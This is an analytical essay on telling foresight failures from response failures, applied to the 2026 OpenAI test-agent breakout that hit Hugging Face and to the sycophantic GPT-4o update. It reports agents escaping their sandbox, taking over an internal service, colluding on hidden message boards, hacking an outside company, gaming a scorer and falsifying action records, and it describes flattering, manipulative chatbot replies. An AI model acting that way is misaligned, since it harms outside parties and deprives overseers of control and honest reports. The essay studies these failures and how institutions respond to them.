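# Failures of Foresight and Failures of Response in Preparing for AI Risks

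## How to tell a failure of foresight from a failure of response

Preparing for AI risks means working out what harm artificial intelligence (AI) might do and putting safeguards in place before it happens. The harms range from a chatbot giving sick people bad advice to a system helping somebody build a biological weapon. The companies that develop AI, the governments that regulate it and the organisations that use it share this work. When one of them is surprised by a harm, critics tend to say it should have been ready. That complaint can refer to either a failure of foresight or a failure of response.

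A *foresight failure* is a harm or capability that arrives without anyone having made a specific, credible forecast of it. In a *response failure*, people who could have acted in time received a specific, credible forecast or warning but did nothing or too little. A *warning* is a forecast or observed sign that somebody has passed to a person who could act on it. A worry in an analyst's notebook doesn't count, nor does a prediction in a journal that no decision-maker reads.

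The two failures need different remedies. Better forecasting and more testing help against failures of foresight, but they do little about failures of response, where the right people already had the information but lacked the authority, money, willingness or plan to act on it. An institution that ignores a good warning and then sets up a forecasting unit will probably ignore most of that unit's good warnings too.

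In a *timing error*, forecasters predict the right kind of event but get its date badly wrong. Safeguards are unfinished if the event comes years early, and the money has gone and people have stopped listening if it comes years late. A *false alarm* is a forecast harm that did not occur, or was far smaller than forecast, for reasons other than prevention. Prevention is excluded because a good warning can lead people to avert the harm, which makes the warning look wrong. Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, cites an example from the historian Avi Shlaim in which analysts predict a war, the attacker realises it has lost the element of surprise and cancels, and the analysts look foolish.

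Timing errors and false alarms can be hard to tell apart at first. According to Betts, Israel's military command put the probability of an Arab attack higher in May 1973 than it did in October, when the attack came. The May estimate would have looked like a false alarm that summer, but by mid-October it looked more like a timing error of five months. Either way, the error was harmful, because the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility with the intelligence officers in May and could not persuade colleagues in October, when he was right.

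### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

Much of the thinking about these failures comes from the study of surprise attacks, especially the Japanese attack on the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on 7 December 1941. American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes, and Washington usually predicted Japan's diplomatic moves and military deployments correctly. *Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1962) reconstructs the intelligence as officials saw it before the attack. The relevant evidence was spread across several government agencies, and nobody at the centre had put it together. Bureaucracy delayed some of it, secrecy rules kept some from people who needed it, and a good deal of other evidence pointed to a Japanese move southward or into Siberia.

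Wohlstetter called the information that points to the coming event *signals*, and the much larger mass that points somewhere else or nowhere *noise*. In a passage reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009), she blames the failure on "a plethora of irrelevant" materials and says the relevant ones were there all along. Signals that now look like plain warnings of an air raid on Hawaii were ambiguous in December 1941, and a few were inconsistent with such a raid.

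By the definitions above, Pearl Harbor is closer to a failure of foresight than people usually think. Signals become a forecast only when somebody assembles them into a claim that a particular thing may happen, and according to Wohlstetter, nobody had done that.

In the foreword to this founding text, the economist Thomas Schelling uses "surprise" to cover both failures. It includes contingencies that occur to no one, as well as procrastination and decisions that drag on. The excerpts in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) include his remark that Pearl Harbor was "a supremely ordinary blunder". Schelling thought the chief danger was "a poverty of expectations", a habit of watching a few familiar threats whether or not they are the likely ones.

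### Warnings that leaders hear and dismiss

Betts argued that major failures of attack warning come mostly from the psychology of leaders rather than from analysts, since leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. Reorganising the agencies will not fix that, and Betts thought the usual proposals (worst-case analysis, an official devil's advocate, merging departments) were either impractical or likely to cause new problems. Analysts who always assume the worst, for example, will raise many false alarms for every real attack.

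Failures of foresight and failures of response affect each other, but they can still leave separate evidence. For example, analysts whose warnings have annoyed a minister will word the next one more softly, and the minister can then complain that it was vague. Betts concluded that intelligence failure is "inseparable from policy failure", which, if true in the strongest sense, would make it pointless to sort cases into the two classes. But records can show whether a forecast existed on a given date and who received it, even if the reasons behind those facts are hard to separate.

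The business scholars Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins call the second failure a predictable surprise. Bazerman (2006), in *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise*, defines this as an event that catches an organisation off guard although its leaders already had all the information they needed to anticipate it. The main example is the attack of 11 September 2001. Terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993. In 1994 hijackers tried to crash an Air France plane into the Eiffel Tower, and in 1995 the US government learned of a failed plot to hijack eleven American airliners at once. Official reports had described the lax screening at American airports. Bazerman concedes that nobody knew hijackers would use four planes to attack New York and Washington, but argues that the government knew enough to fix the screening.

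Bazerman and Watkins trace such surprises to cognitive, organisational and political barriers together, and warn against picking one. The cognitive barriers include a rosy view of one's own prospects, self-serving ideas about who should pay, and a strong preference for money now (many people would rather have $20,000 today than $24,000 in a year). People are also reluctant to pay for protection against a disaster they have never seen. Perhaps the most telling barrier is that people prefer harm by inaction to harm by action. Bazerman describes a study by Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron, who asked people about vaccinating children against a disease that would kill 10 in 10,000. The vaccine itself would kill fewer, but many participants would not accept even one death from it. Watkins and Bazerman recommend three steps, according to *Predictable Surprises* from Harvard's Program on Negotiation.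 Only the first, recognising a threat, is foresight. The other two are giving the threat priority and mobilising against it.

Wohlstetter's book more or less supplies the obvious objection that one can pick out "all the information" only afterwards. In August 2001 the Air France hijacking was one item among thousands, so it is unclear why it should count as a warning. The best answer is probably that a forecast needs only to be specific enough to pick out a safeguard. "Hijackers could board with knives and use the plane as a weapon" names no date or target, but it was enough to justify better screening and stronger cockpit doors. It would not have justified grounding every aircraft on September 11. By that standard, 9/11 was a failure of response in airport security, but much closer to a failure of foresight about the plot itself.

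Research on wars and mass atrocities has examined the same problem. Campaigners and scholars had long described a "warning-response gap", in which governments hear that violence is coming and do not act. Meyer and Otto (2016), in *How to warn*, argue that this literature puts too much weight on political will and takes the quality of the warnings for granted. They call for a clearer distinction between signs of trouble and actual warnings. Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, treat a warning as an attempt to persuade, which may fail because of the speaker, the message or the listener.

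The NYU Center on International Cooperation finds in *Warning without response* that even robust early-warning systems rarely lead to timely political action and seldom come with a set of preventive actions. AI developers have tried to address the lack of planned actions by writing down in advance what they will do. A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. It may set *capability thresholds*, which are defined levels of ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards. An *if-then commitment* is a promise to take a named action if a named condition occurs. The condition is called the *trigger* and may be a test result, an incident or a forecast probability.

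### Four questions to ask of any case

To sort a case, it helps to take four questions in order and to answer each from documents of the time.

1. **Was there a dated, specific forecast?** If there was none, the case is a foresight failure. "AI could be misused" will not do. The forecast has to describe the kind of event well enough for somebody to choose a safeguard against it, and there has to be proof that it existed beforehand.
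2. **Did it reach someone with the power to act?** A forecast can exist for years without becoming a warning.
3. **Was the lead time longer than the response time?** *Lead time* runs from the warning to the event. *Response time* is how long it takes to put the safeguard in place once somebody has decided to. If a warning comes twelve months ahead, the safeguard takes three months and the board argues for ten, there was enough time and the board wasted it.
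4. **Was the action adequate?** Only a case that gets a yes to the first three questions and a no here is a response failure. If the answer is yes all the way down, there may be no failure at all, even if some harm got through.

A case that drops out at the second or third question fits neither definition neatly. Somebody foresaw the event, but nobody who could act heard in time. Recording where such a case dropped out is better than forcing it into either class, because it needs a different remedy from both, such as a better route for warnings or a safeguard that can be put in place faster.

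The European Union's experience of the Arab uprisings, which began in Tunisia in December 2010, illustrates both questions. Ikani and Meyer (2022), in *The underlying causes of strategic surprise in EU foreign policy*, report that the EU's intelligence centre, INTCEN, had produced a paper three years earlier that anticipated key aspects of the uprisings. The answer to the first question is only partly yes, because the paper's title used the phrase "worst case scenarios", which implied that they were unlikely. The answer to the second is mostly no. Few people received the paper, and the EU had no settled procedure for early warnings. INTCEN staff complained that their confidential reports ended up in a basement reading room in Brussels, while EU missions in the Arab countries had no secure way to read them. EU officers in Tunis sent increasingly worried messages in late 2010, but by then only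 weeks of lead time remained. It is therefore misleading to say that the EU ignored the warnings.

Ikani and Meyer divide the path from threat to action into six tasks: setting priorities, collecting evidence, analysing it, communicating the result, getting it accepted, and deciding. The first three belong to foresight and the last two to response. Communication is where the two meet, and in the Tunisian case it seems to be where most of the trouble lay. (Why organisations lose warnings even after they have received them is a subject in itself.)

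### When ignoring a warning is correct

The fourth question needs a standard for "adequate", and the simplest one comes from weather forecasting, where a fruit grower has to decide whether to heat the orchard on a night that may or may not freeze. Under the *cost-loss rule*, protection is worth buying when the probability of the loss exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents:

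p > C / L

Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and would prevent a loss of $200 million that otherwise has probability p. Without the safeguard, the expected loss is p × $200 million, so the safeguard is worth buying if p is above 20/200, or 10%.

Now suppose a warning puts the probability of a loss of 200 at 4%, and the safeguard costs 20. The expected loss is only 8, so the institution rightly declines the safeguard. If the event then happens, the decision was still correct given what the institution knew. Across 100 such warnings, an institution that always buys the safeguard spends 2,000, while one that never does can expect about four disasters, which cost 800 in total. The second institution is 1,200 better off, but its files contain a dated, specific warning of each disaster. An investigator who found those warnings could easily mistake good policy for negligence.

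At 15%, the result is reversed. A hundred refusals would lead to about fifteen disasters and a total loss of 3,000, compared with 2,000 for protection in all hundred cases. All hundred refusals would be mistakes, including the eighty-five or so that nobody will investigate because no disaster followed.

Three things complicate this for AI. The first is the size of the loss. If the safeguard still costs 20 but the loss would be 20,000, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and "it was very unlikely" is no longer much of a defence. Betts repeats a story about an official who served in the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950, denied predictions of war every year, and supposedly said, "I was only wrong twice." He was right in almost every year, but his two mistakes were about the world wars. The rule also treats a loss of 200 as ten times as bad as a loss of 20, which understates the case for protection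 if the larger loss would destroy the institution.

An institution can usually choose from more than one safeguard. Suppose a partial measure costs 2 and prevents 60 of the 200. Its threshold is about 3.3%, so at 4% it is worth buying even though the full safeguard is not. An institution that did nothing on a 4% warning may have been right to reject the full safeguard but wrong to reject the partial one. It could also wait for more evidence. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a decision analysis that returns to Pearl Harbor, treats the analyst's choice as one between raising the alarm now and waiting until the picture is clearer. Waiting makes sense only while the lead time is still longer than the response time.

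Many warnings about AI come with no probability attached. In those cases, it may help to apply the rule in reverse, by working out how unlikely the event would have had to be for inaction to make sense and then checking whether anyone at the time believed it was that unlikely. If inaction made sense only below a probability of 0.1%, and the institution's own staff were talking about a 5% chance, there is no need to settle the exact figure.

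### Hindsight, and the forecasts nobody remembers

Telling the two failures apart depends on knowing how probable the event looked beforehand, and people judge that badly once they know the outcome. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after it has happened than it was before. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments in 1975. Students read a short account of a war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, with four possible outcomes. Fischhoff told one group nothing about how the war ended, and told each of the other groups that a different one of the four outcomes had happened. All the students then used the account to estimate how likely each outcome had been.

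Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a probability of about 34%, while those who believed that the British had won gave it about 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the figures were about 21% and 38%. Everyone read the same text, and most of the endings presented as true were false, so the students cannot have been picking up on a real clue. In another experiment, Fischhoff asked participants to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and the bias remained. With Ruth Beyth, he also asked students to estimate the chances of various results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later to recall their estimates. They tended to remember giving higher estimates than they actually had for results they believed had happened.

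Under the cost-loss rule, those numbers lead to opposite decisions. If a safeguard is worth buying above 50%, someone looking at the evidence beforehand would estimate 34% and decline it, while someone looking at the same evidence afterwards would estimate 57% and condemn that decision. Interviews can't be relied on to correct this. Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues (2016) explain in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* that new knowledge either changes the memory of what one used to think or biases the attempt to reconstruct it. An engineer who says "we all knew" may be sincere and still wrong, so a dated email is better evidence than a confident recollection.

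Besides the effect of hindsight on how people judge a single forecast, there is a selection problem with forecasts in general. People look for predictions after something has happened and find the ones that came true. Suppose a regulator receives 500 specific warnings over some years, each with a 2% chance of coming true. About ten will. Journalists will find those ten, and the regulator will appear to have ignored ten good warnings, because no one has a reason to look at the other 490. Warnings that worked are also overlooked, for the reason Shlaim gave.

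The selection problem affects any set of cases chosen because something went wrong, and reading each case carefully does not fix it. It helps to find out how many warnings of similar weight the same people received, and how many of those proved correct. For AI these numbers are often unknown, and a verdict of response failure should then be a little less confident than the documents alone would justify.

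### What would change the verdict

Fairly small pieces of evidence can overturn most of these classifications. A supposed failure of foresight becomes a failure of response if someone finds a specific forecast from before the event, proof that a person with authority received it (such as a reply or meeting minutes), and reason to think an affordable safeguard could have been ready in time. All three are needed, because a forecast alone shows only that someone had the right idea.

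An apparent response failure is milder than it looks if the famous warning was vague in the original, went to someone who could not act on it, gave a probability below the cost-loss threshold, or came too late. The Rwandan genocide of 1994, a standard example of an ignored warning, may be such a case. Duck of Minerva's *Conflict prevention and early warnings* (2011) describes a three-year project in which researchers led by Christoph Meyer found that valid warnings appeared only once the conflict was escalating, and concluded that outsiders could not have prevented it. If they are right, the third question rules out a response failure, at least for prevention. But the killing went on for about a hundred days, and whether governments could have limited it is a separate question with its own lead time.

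Whether a failure was one of foresight or response can also depend on whose failure it was. In *An analytical framework for postmortems of European foreign policy*, Ikani, Guttmann and Meyer (2020) recommend asking who was surprised, in what way and when, before asking who was to blame. According to Ikani and Meyer, the United States gave accurate warnings, in public and in private, four months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Josep Borrell, then the EU's foreign policy chief, later said that Brussels had been "quite reluctant to believe" them. American tactical intelligence also helped the Ukrainian authorities beat back the attack on Kyiv. The United States therefore succeeded in foresight, while the EU seems to have failed in its response, provided that it could have done something useful in those four months.

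## OpenAI's test agents and the Hugging Face intrusion of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task on its own, often for hours, using tools such as a command line. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. It had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

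Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes roughly 5% of it to the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The immediate damage was limited, though *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) points out that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm.

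OpenAI later published a dated account of what its staff had noticed and what they did about it, which makes this case easier to judge than most. Two outside groups also investigated: METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation where Greenblatt works. But Greenblatt explains that their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, not the safeguards or OpenAI's response. The record of warnings therefore depends on OpenAI's own account.

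### What OpenAI's staff saw before the intrusion

According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the trouble began in the spring. On 8 May an agent in a training run tried and failed to get online because it could not complete its task without the internet. On 12 May another agent left a note on a shared internal service asking other agents for a missing file. By the next day more agents had found such notes and started to write their own, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. OpenAI mentions no human reaction to any of this, and it seems to have pieced the events together only in the summer.

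On 26 May, agents got online. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and other cases of forbidden internet access. This is the earliest sign in the report that anyone noticed the agents' behavior at the time. OpenAI does not say in either of its August accounts whom the team told.

A month later, on 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the shared service. The next day, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using the service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

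The agents' heavy traffic brought the service down late on 4 July. Another alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found an unauthorised user account and other evidence of an administrator-level takeover. They took the service offline that day and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July they had closed the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to the service's developer. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Responders had identified the agents' message board on 27 June, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about it at this point, or what it meant that the agents were communicating.

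By 8 July agents had got back online by a different route and set up a new board. Their intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as an ordinary customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's network led OpenAI staff to the agents. The staff linked the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed the link publicly on 21 July.

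OpenAI assembled much of this list of events afterwards, from a review of millions of records, so the build-up looks more obvious now than it did at the time. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) presents the events as several warning signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on, but only the observations of late May, 27 June and 5 July were warnings, because people saw them at the time. In Wohlstetter's terms, the notes of early May were signals that nobody had yet separated from the noise.

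OpenAI writes in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post of the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it writes that they "should" have. Constantin's (2026) headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than either statement. An earlier response might also have failed, since the repairs of 5 and 6 July kept the agents offline for only about two days.

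### The employees who complained about monitoring

*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted by Business Standard, describes emails from two employees who complained to top executives months before the intrusion. They worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the company takes all safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for raising them, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026).

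The story gives no dates for the emails and describes them as being about monitoring in general rather than agents escaping from a test. That would normally make them too vague to count as a specific warning, but they were about a particular safeguard, monitoring, and it was the right one. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's *chain of thought* (the working notes it writes while reasoning) and flags suspicious behaviour. It used this software on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests.

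OpenAI says the version of its monitoring it now uses would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be a little generous, because OpenAI improved the monitoring with hindsight from the investigation. Even so, if the emails are as the employees describe them, executives heard about the gap in time to close it and decided that the release schedule mattered more.

### What people had forecast in public

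Booth reports that observers saw the intrusion as the first real instance of a loss of control that researchers had "long worried about". The behavior behind it, *reward hacking*, had also been known for years. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task without doing it as its designers intended. OpenAI published a well-known example a decade ago, in which an agent playing a boat-racing game circled repeatedly to collect the same targets and never finished the race.

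A closer precedent dates from September 2024, when OpenAI described a hacking test of its model o1. One of the machines o1 was supposed to attack had failed to start because of a bug. The model explored the surrounding test system, found a badly configured part and used it to get the answer. OpenAI therefore knew, almost two years before the intrusion, that a model given a broken hacking task might exploit the test's own infrastructure.

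In April 2025, former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published a scenario called AI 2027. In its January 2027 entry, the safety team at a leading AI company finds that the company's newest agent might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection if it escaped. OpenAI's agents showed part of that ability six months before the scenario's date.

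These forecasts were specific enough to suggest safeguards, such as cutting test machines off from everything else and monitoring the agents, but none described hundreds of agents from separate tests finding one another and working together.

### What surprised an investigator

Ajeya Cotra was one of the three outside investigators, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices and studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work. She later wrote that she had gone in with a fundamentally wrong idea of what had happened, and listed five surprises. The figures below come from the investigators' report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

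1. **The number of agents.** Cotra had assumed that a few agents got out separately, or that one agent had launched some helpers. In fact roughly 1,200 agents communicated with one another and about 700 of them took part in the attack.
2. **The messages.** She had read that agents were leaving notes for each other and suspected that the press had garbled something. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week on the main board alone.
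3. **The purpose of the attack.** She had expected the agents to be stealing answers. They had already found a general way to produce the answers, and most attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it.
4. **The cooperation.** Some agents put their own tasks at risk, or ended their runs early, to get information that only other agents could use.
5. **The tampering.** Agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, though all those that the investigators saw were small trials, and the target was the automated scorer rather than human readers.

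Cotra's surprise is indirect evidence of what people had forecast before May, because she was guessing after the event. Her hindsight probably makes the evidence stronger, since she knew that several models had escaped and hacked a real company and still guessed far too low. Somebody forecasting in April without that knowledge would presumably have guessed lower still. So the common reading, that people foresaw the kind of event but not its scale, seems about right.

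The scale may not excuse anybody. The obvious safeguards against a single agent that gets online without permission are to stop the run and find out how it happened, and those would have worked just as well against a thousand agents.

The number of agents matters more for the size of the loss, *L* in the cost-loss rule. If the on-call staff of 27 June pictured one or two overeager agents, the worst outcome they imagined may have been a broken internal service. A large group is more dangerous because any agent can share what it finds with the others, so closing one route works only until one of them finds another.

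The wait since May had also made the problem worse. The agents that set up the new board on 8 July came from a model that OpenAI had been training while the earlier board existed and internet access was open. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind that model, it found that serious unauthorised communication had risen sharply during the run. Training rewards whatever behaviour gets results, so each week that OpenAI left the earlier board in place may have taught the model to use such boards.

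Cotra ended by forecasting, in late August 2026, that within six months the most advanced agents would probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and keep it running. Because she specified the kind of event and a date, roughly the end of February 2027, no AI company will be able to call it a failure of foresight if it happens.

### What OpenAI and others did afterwards

OpenAI stopped all work on the research model on 25 July. By late August it had also paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) on its latest models intended for release. It moved staff to security and safety work and then resumed some training under new controls, but its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August.

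OpenAI also now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, responders confirmed that the activity was real, but the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. The new rule would have required a pause if the alert had counted as one of the most severe. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that this was unclear in July.

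A second pause came in September, when OpenAI halted training of its most advanced models, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026). On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised task and at reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). The agents had shown both faults in July.

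The decision meant giving up a launch planned for October. It is the clearest case in this episode of a warning that worked, because a bad test result reached people who could act on it, and they did. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) gives OpenAI credit for this but argues that a private company should not be the one to decide. Jackson has a point, since OpenAI executives had reportedly put the schedule first only months earlier.

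Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed incidents in which their most advanced systems left test environments and attacked other computers without the company's knowledge, according to 凤凰网's summary of the New York Times story. In 杨's account of the same story, OpenAI had the most cases, more than ten, including attempts to break into the websites of American government agencies. If four developers had similar incidents within a few months, one careless on-call team is unlikely to be the cause.

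The intrusion soon drew inquiries from a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and, separately, the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida, according to *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026). Constantin adds that European rules may not cover the model that OpenAI blames. In July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies had already signed an open letter calling for slower development.

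In early October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, two of whom had helped investigate the intrusion. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they allege that the company punished them for speaking up about safety or for working closely with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they repeatedly broke its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. The three also warned that the dismissals were frightening their former colleagues. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, such fear could make employees less willing to report another sign like the one in late May.

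### OpenAI's explanation and its critics

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", in which some of the test's tasks were impossible, the agents would not give up, and messages from other agents drew them away from their own work. The message board data support the part about impossible tasks, since 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there were among the 198 of 898 (about 22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

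The word "rare" is harder to accept, because each part of the incident had happened before on the same systems, though the combination may have been unusual. By OpenAI's own chronology, agents with blocked tasks had looked for forbidden ways out on 8 May, had found one by 26 May, and had taken over an internal service in June.

OpenAI also says the agents were running without the protections its customers get. In a test it built afterwards, ChatGPT's normal setup and instructions could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This is reassuring about ChatGPT, but it suggests that for internal tests OpenAI had removed most of the protection in the model's instructions while relying on an isolation system that agents had already beaten.

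OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the intrusion mainly as a security issue and only later as *misalignment*, meaning that the models were pursuing their tasks in ways nobody wanted. This mistake would explain the response of 5 and 6 July. A security team that finds a vulnerability fixes it, cleans up and restarts the system, which is sensible when the attacker is outside. Here the attackers were OpenAI's own models, so restarting the system set them running again.

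Critics think OpenAI still hasn't gone far enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the company treats the problem as mostly prosaic and that its technical report contains none of its employees' reasoning. As a result, readers know that the on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June, but not what risk they thought they were taking or whether they believed they had the authority to stop it.

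Nguyen and colleagues object to the words "rogue" and "misaligned", which they say shift attention from management's decisions to the software's behaviour. The record of warnings partly supports them, because people decided to let the run continue, restart the tests and leave the monitors off. But that doesn't make it wrong to talk about misalignment. Kokotajlo, whom 杨 quotes, blames both poor security and careless training that produced models inclined to do such things. He adds that other AI companies are not much better.

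The outside investigation can't settle this dispute, because its findings are good evidence about the agents but provide little about the managers. METR took no payment for it, apart from about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version, but METR says the report notes any removal that was important to the conclusions. METR also admits that it didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of its judgements in drafting, though it stands by its findings.

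### The four questions applied

*Was there a dated, specific forecast?* Nobody had predicted an attack on Hugging Face, but public forecasts covered that kind of event. From late May, OpenAI's staff had better evidence than those forecasts because they had seen agents in their tests get past the network controls and go online. That evidence was specific enough to justify stopping the tests.

It is unknown whether the late-May observation reached anyone who could act on it. On 27 June, information reached on-call staff whose advice decided whether the run continued. On 5 July, it clearly reached people who could act, because they took a whole service offline the same day. Even then, the leaders in charge did not know what their colleagues had worked out about the message board.

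There was enough time to stop the tests before the intrusion, which began 46 days after the late-May observation, 14 days after the 27 June alert and 6 days after the 5 July alert. Building a properly isolated test system might have taken more than 46 days. On 19 July, responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the 12:03 alert, and by the next day they had blocked the test altogether.

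*Was the action adequate?* The restart of 7 July is the weakest decision in the record. Two days after confirming that agents had taken over an internal system, the staff put the agents back to work without knowing why it had happened. If keeping the tests closed for two more weeks would have delayed work by two weeks, and a breach would delay training by ten, the longer closure is worth it when the chance of a breach is above 20%. Counting the harm to other companies lowers that threshold. Since the model mainly involved was not for release, holding up its tests need not have delayed a launch.

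The advice of 27 June is more forgivable. A test that asks agents to hack things will set off hacking alerts, and most of them may not indicate a real problem. OpenAI has not said how many similar alerts its staff had dealt with that month. If there were only two or three, letting the run continue was a serious lapse. If there were hundreds, it was an understandable and common mistake, because people get used to alerts and to small breaches that have so far done no harm.

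This was therefore a failure of response by OpenAI, fairly certainly from 5 July and probably from 27 June. The dates of the two employees' emails could show that the failure began months earlier and that responsibility lay with the executives rather than the on-call staff. OpenAI's failure of foresight was limited to how many agents would take part and how well they would work together.

Hugging Face, by contrast, had no warning from OpenAI, whose staff did not know that their agents were attacking anyone outside the company. All the signs were in OpenAI's records. OpenAI's investigators later found that agents had been using strangers' Hugging Face accounts during unrelated training work as early as 13 May.

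## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, made the chatbot flatter its users and agree with them far too readily. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

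Much of the evidence of trouble with the GPT-4o update had been in published papers for more than two years, whereas the best evidence in the Hugging Face case was in OpenAI's own records.

### Why training on approval produces flattery

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is false or bad for them. One likely cause is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Developers show people pairs of replies, ask which is better, and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict their choices. They then train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. If people choose the agreeable reply a little too often, the reward model learns to give agreeable replies higher scores.

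Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a small bias can have a large effect. In an idealised version of RLHF, training changes the probability of each reply like this:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

Here r is the reply's score, and β is how hard the developer pushes the model towards high scores. Suppose a user says something false. Before training, the model agrees 30% of the time, and agreeing replies score half a point more than corrections. At β = 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 1.65, so the model agrees 41% of the time. At β = 4, with the same slight preference among the people who rated the replies, training multiplies the odds by about 7.4, and the model agrees 76% of the time.

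Researchers disagree about how much human approval is to blame for sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training. After the models had learned to imitate example answers, but before preference training, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by about 4 percentage points on average.

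The source of the approval also matters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of human choices and found only a weak overall preference for agreement. But one set came from Chatbot Arena, a site where ordinary users vote on replies to their own questions. When those users had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, they favoured the more agreeable reply by a margin of 23 points. In another set, recruited annotators in five countries slightly favoured the less agreeable reply. A thumbs-up in ChatGPT is much closer to a Chatbot Arena vote than to a recruited annotator's judgement.

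### What researchers had measured before 2025

Ajeya Cotra raised the concern in a 2021 blog post. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, a rival developer, built a test for it. A made-up user gives a short biography and some opinions, then asks the model a question about politics, philosophy or language research with two possible answers. The score is the share of answers that match the user's views. Scores rose with model size, up to the largest model they tried, which had 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). RLHF did not reduce the problem and sometimes made it worse. When Yang and colleagues ran this test on their three models, the finished versions agreed with the user 92% to 94% of the time.

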